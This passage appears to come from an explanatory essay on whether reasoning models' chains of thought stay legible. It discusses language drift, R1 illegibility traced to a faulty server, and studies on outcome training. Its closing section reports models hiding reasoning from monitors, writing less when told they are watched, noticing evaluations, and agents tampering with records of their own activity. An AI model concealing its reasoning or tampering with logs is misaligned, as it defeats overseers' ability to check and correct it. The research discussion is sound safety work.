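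1a3orn, another forum writer, looked for the beginnings of a private language in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning. The test puzzles asked for the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces, abbreviated names and occasionally switched to Chinese. These changes often saved no tokens, which counts against the possibility that they were a new token-saving code developed because DeepSeek had penalized long reasoning. "Dog" is one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two. 1a3orn found that one shortened passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out.

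The Chinese contained a spelling mistake that also suggests a human source. The model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, "also don't know". The last characters sound the same, so people who type Chinese by pronunciation easily confuse them. A language model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from people who do. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating hurried human notes. That explains where the shorthand came from, but training may still have made it more common.

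Reasoning can also switch to a different language and stay fluent. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on reasoning in Greek, describes how reinforcement learning is known to push a model's reasoning back to its dominant language. It cites an experiment with a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency restored it without reducing accuracy. An English speaker could easily read the inconsistent reasoning, though it might be useless to a Greek reader.

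### DeepSeek R1 on another server

Until April 2026, the main evidence of unreadable reasoning outside OpenAI was Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose ran DeepSeek's R1 through Targon, one of many companies that can sell access to the model because its parameters are public. nostalgebraist suspected that Targon's server was badly configured, because the garbled passages looked like words drawn at random, and badly configured servers produced the same thing in final answers.

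nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with Jose's own code and a different provider, Novita. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read, with higher scores for less legible text.

| | Targon (original) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
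| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No reasoning from Novita scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of the Targon samples scored 7 or more. Both companies apparently stored the model's numbers in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. Weaker performance on Novita doesn't explain its clearer text either. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 48 percent of Novita's answers were wrong, compared with 78 percent of Targon's.

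Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had overstated the illegibility of some reasoning that was only hard to follow. R1's reputation for nonsensical phrases thus comes largely from a faulty server, which makes it less puzzling that R1's reasoning helped weak models so much in Roytburg and colleagues' comparison. Layzell's oscilloscope had similarly misled its user, because it turned out to be part of the circuit it was measuring.

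The re-run doesn't cover every model in the paper. Jose thinks the results for QwQ, a model from the Qwen family, depend less on the provider, but is not confident of this. The re-run also didn't test R1-Zero, which DeepSeek reported had poor readability. But the claim that outcome training makes reasoning illegible by default needs examples from several independent developers, and R1 had seemed to be one of the best examples.

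### Whether drift is the default

Schoen argues that outcome-based training leads to significant semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. Schoen compares the result to hasty personal notes, whose shorthand develops until nobody else can read it, rather than to an alien language or endless repetition. Reasoning written this way might be useless as evidence of what a model intended, even if the model never tried to hide anything.

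Besides o3, Schoen points to R1-Zero and OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments, where solutions became harder to read as accuracy improved. A paper from Meta reports that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning, because it earns less reward, but can increase later if some gibberish attempts succeed. nostalgebraist accepts this as some evidence that training can reinforce gibberish.

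But nostalgebraist has also read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other model families, and found all of it much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. The samples from o3 before safety training lack the repetitive loops, but nostalgebraist still finds them harder to read than R1-Zero's. On this view, o3's style is an accident of a poorly constrained training process, and other models stayed readable because the text they started from led them to reason readably.

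1a3orn agrees that o3 is the outlier and expects the strange text to disappear, since it brings no gain and companies have good reasons to remove it. OpenAI's later models add little evidence on this. 1a3orn suspects that they learned from o3's reasoning. If so, they inherited their odd words, and counting each model separately would count the same evidence several times. 1a3orn had also suspected OpenAI and Apollo of publishing only the strangest one in a thousand examples, but withdrew this after seeing the word counts.

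The dispute is hard to settle from released models such as Anthropic's. Their reasoning is mostly plain English, which seems to count against Schoen, but some of it accidentally reached the graders in training, as Redwood Research pointed out in its criticism. Schoen suspects that every Claude model has had significant training pressure on its reasoning, directly or through the examples it learned from.

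nostalgebraist replies that Anthropic says it stopped deliberately supervising reasoning from Claude 4.5 onwards, although later models first learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. This fits the idea that a good start is enough. In the accidents, the graders apparently had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning, so it isn't obvious that they favoured clear English. OpenAI's direct training on o3's reasoning, after all, seems to have made it less readable.

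nostalgebraist and Schoen each make a fair objection to the other. nostalgebraist asks what would count against Schoen's view if every readable model might be readable because of undisclosed pressure. Schoen objects that blaming each unreadable model on a new training fault can explain any result after the fact. Outsiders usually don't know whether a company graded its model's reasoning, filtered it for readability or started from an older model's traces, and a model's published parameters don't reveal this.

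The idea of a good start has some experimental support. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether that reasoning leads an outside checker to the same answer. Outcome rewards alone did not ensure either. But when supervised training came first, both measures improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. A model could still score well on both while using private terms like o3's "watchers".

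### A proof that drift is possible

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to separate what outcome training permits from what it causes. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = Eₓ[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where π is the model, P is the way people would write, x is a problem, and the probabilities cover the reasoning and the answer together. They prove that drift has no upper limit under outcome training. The reward depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, so a model can change the reasoning that leads to it as much as it likes without losing reward. Supervised training does have a limit, because it keeps the model close to a fixed collection of examples.

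Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They suggest that making reasoning easier to monitor may therefore reduce performance at the frontier. But their definition of drift includes the answers. Suppose that people get a problem wrong 10 percent of the time and that a model reasons exactly as they do:

| Model's error rate | Drift |
|---|---|
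| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

The drift grows without limit as the errors disappear, although the reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem does not require the reasoning to change. They argue that if a model writes human-like but wrong reasoning and then correctly answers a problem people can't solve, it must be using the words differently than people do. But the model could instead write new, correct reasoning in plain English, which would count as drift only because people seldom write it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable makes a model perform worse.

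They expect outcome training to cause drift on tasks that require behaviour the starting model doesn't already have, but they don't claim it always does. To test this, they trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, five times with outcome rewards and five times on worked examples. They adapted Roytburg and colleagues' test of legibility, asking other small models to guess each solution's answer without seeing the problem.

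| Starting model | Accuracy at the start | After outcome training | After supervised training | Legibility, outcome minus supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Starting accuracy counts a problem as solved if either the model's first or last answer was right. Many of Qwen's gains came from learning to stop after answering, and its reasoning stayed as legible as with supervised training. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their outcome-trained reasoning was harder to follow, even when compared at similar accuracy. It was also less legible to models from other runs of the same training, which suggests that the runs had changed the models' reasoning in different ways.

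This supports the idea that drift depends on the task, but Llama and Gemma still got most problems wrong. In one example, Llama confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could also be an ordinary mistake. Muddled reasoning would also be hard for other models to follow, even if every word kept its usual meaning.

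### Whether the odd words do any work

Removing the strange passages and letting the model continue is a test much like Thompson's clamping of cells. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose ran this test, and performance fell considerably. Even after the R1 re-run, Jose still considers the result interesting as a sign that models get some use out of illegible text.

The comparison with the chip is weaker here because clamping a cell leaves the rest of the circuit's wiring intact, while every later word in a chain of thought depends on the words before it. Cutting passages may leave the model with a text unlike anything it normally writes, which could reduce accuracy even if the missing words had contributed nothing. Replacing each passage with a plain English version would be more informative. If the answers stayed just as good, that would show that the model needs the content of the passages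 but not their strange wording.

Some of o3's text seems to do nothing, like the cells Thompson could clamp without affecting his circuit's behavior. nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about a string of its own odd words until it worked out what they meant. The model tried counting letters, looking for synonyms and shifting the alphabet, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row without identifying it as the kind of text it was trying to explain.

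Schoen agrees that such repetition almost certainly does nothing, but disagrees that all the odd words are useless. Removing "watchers" from a sentence about who might check the work would remove part of the reasoning. nostalgebraist likewise expects that removing all the unusual terms at once would do damage. Testing them one by one could miss this. Similarly, some cells in the corner of Thompson's chip had a noticeable effect only when he clamped them together.

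Whether strange text is useful also depends on what it is compared with. The R1 re-run suggests that garbled reasoning is worse than clear reasoning. Jose points out that garbled reasoning may still be better than stopping early, and nostalgebraist accepts that the re-run did not test this. In an earlier analysis with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. The more legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

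### Reasoning that stays off the page

The most recent warnings are more about how much a model can do without writing anything than about strange words. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published its findings on how easily monitors can catch unwanted behaviour (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

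*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for those that previously tested models could solve. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

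Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect models to keep writing down their reasoning, one of which was that hard problems require it. That reason still applies to problems a model can't solve without writing, but models can now solve much harder problems without writing than they could before. On those problems, a trace can be readable and still contain little of the reasoning that produced the answer.

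Models also respond to being watched. In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote plainly that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both acknowledge that their newer models are harder to monitor, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Even so, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning remained transparent.

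Reinforcement learning is only partly responsible for these changes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models can do more without written reasoning if their pretrained versions predict text better, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

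draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning. OpenAI has published how the two are related in its own models, and draganover wants the other leading companies to do the same.
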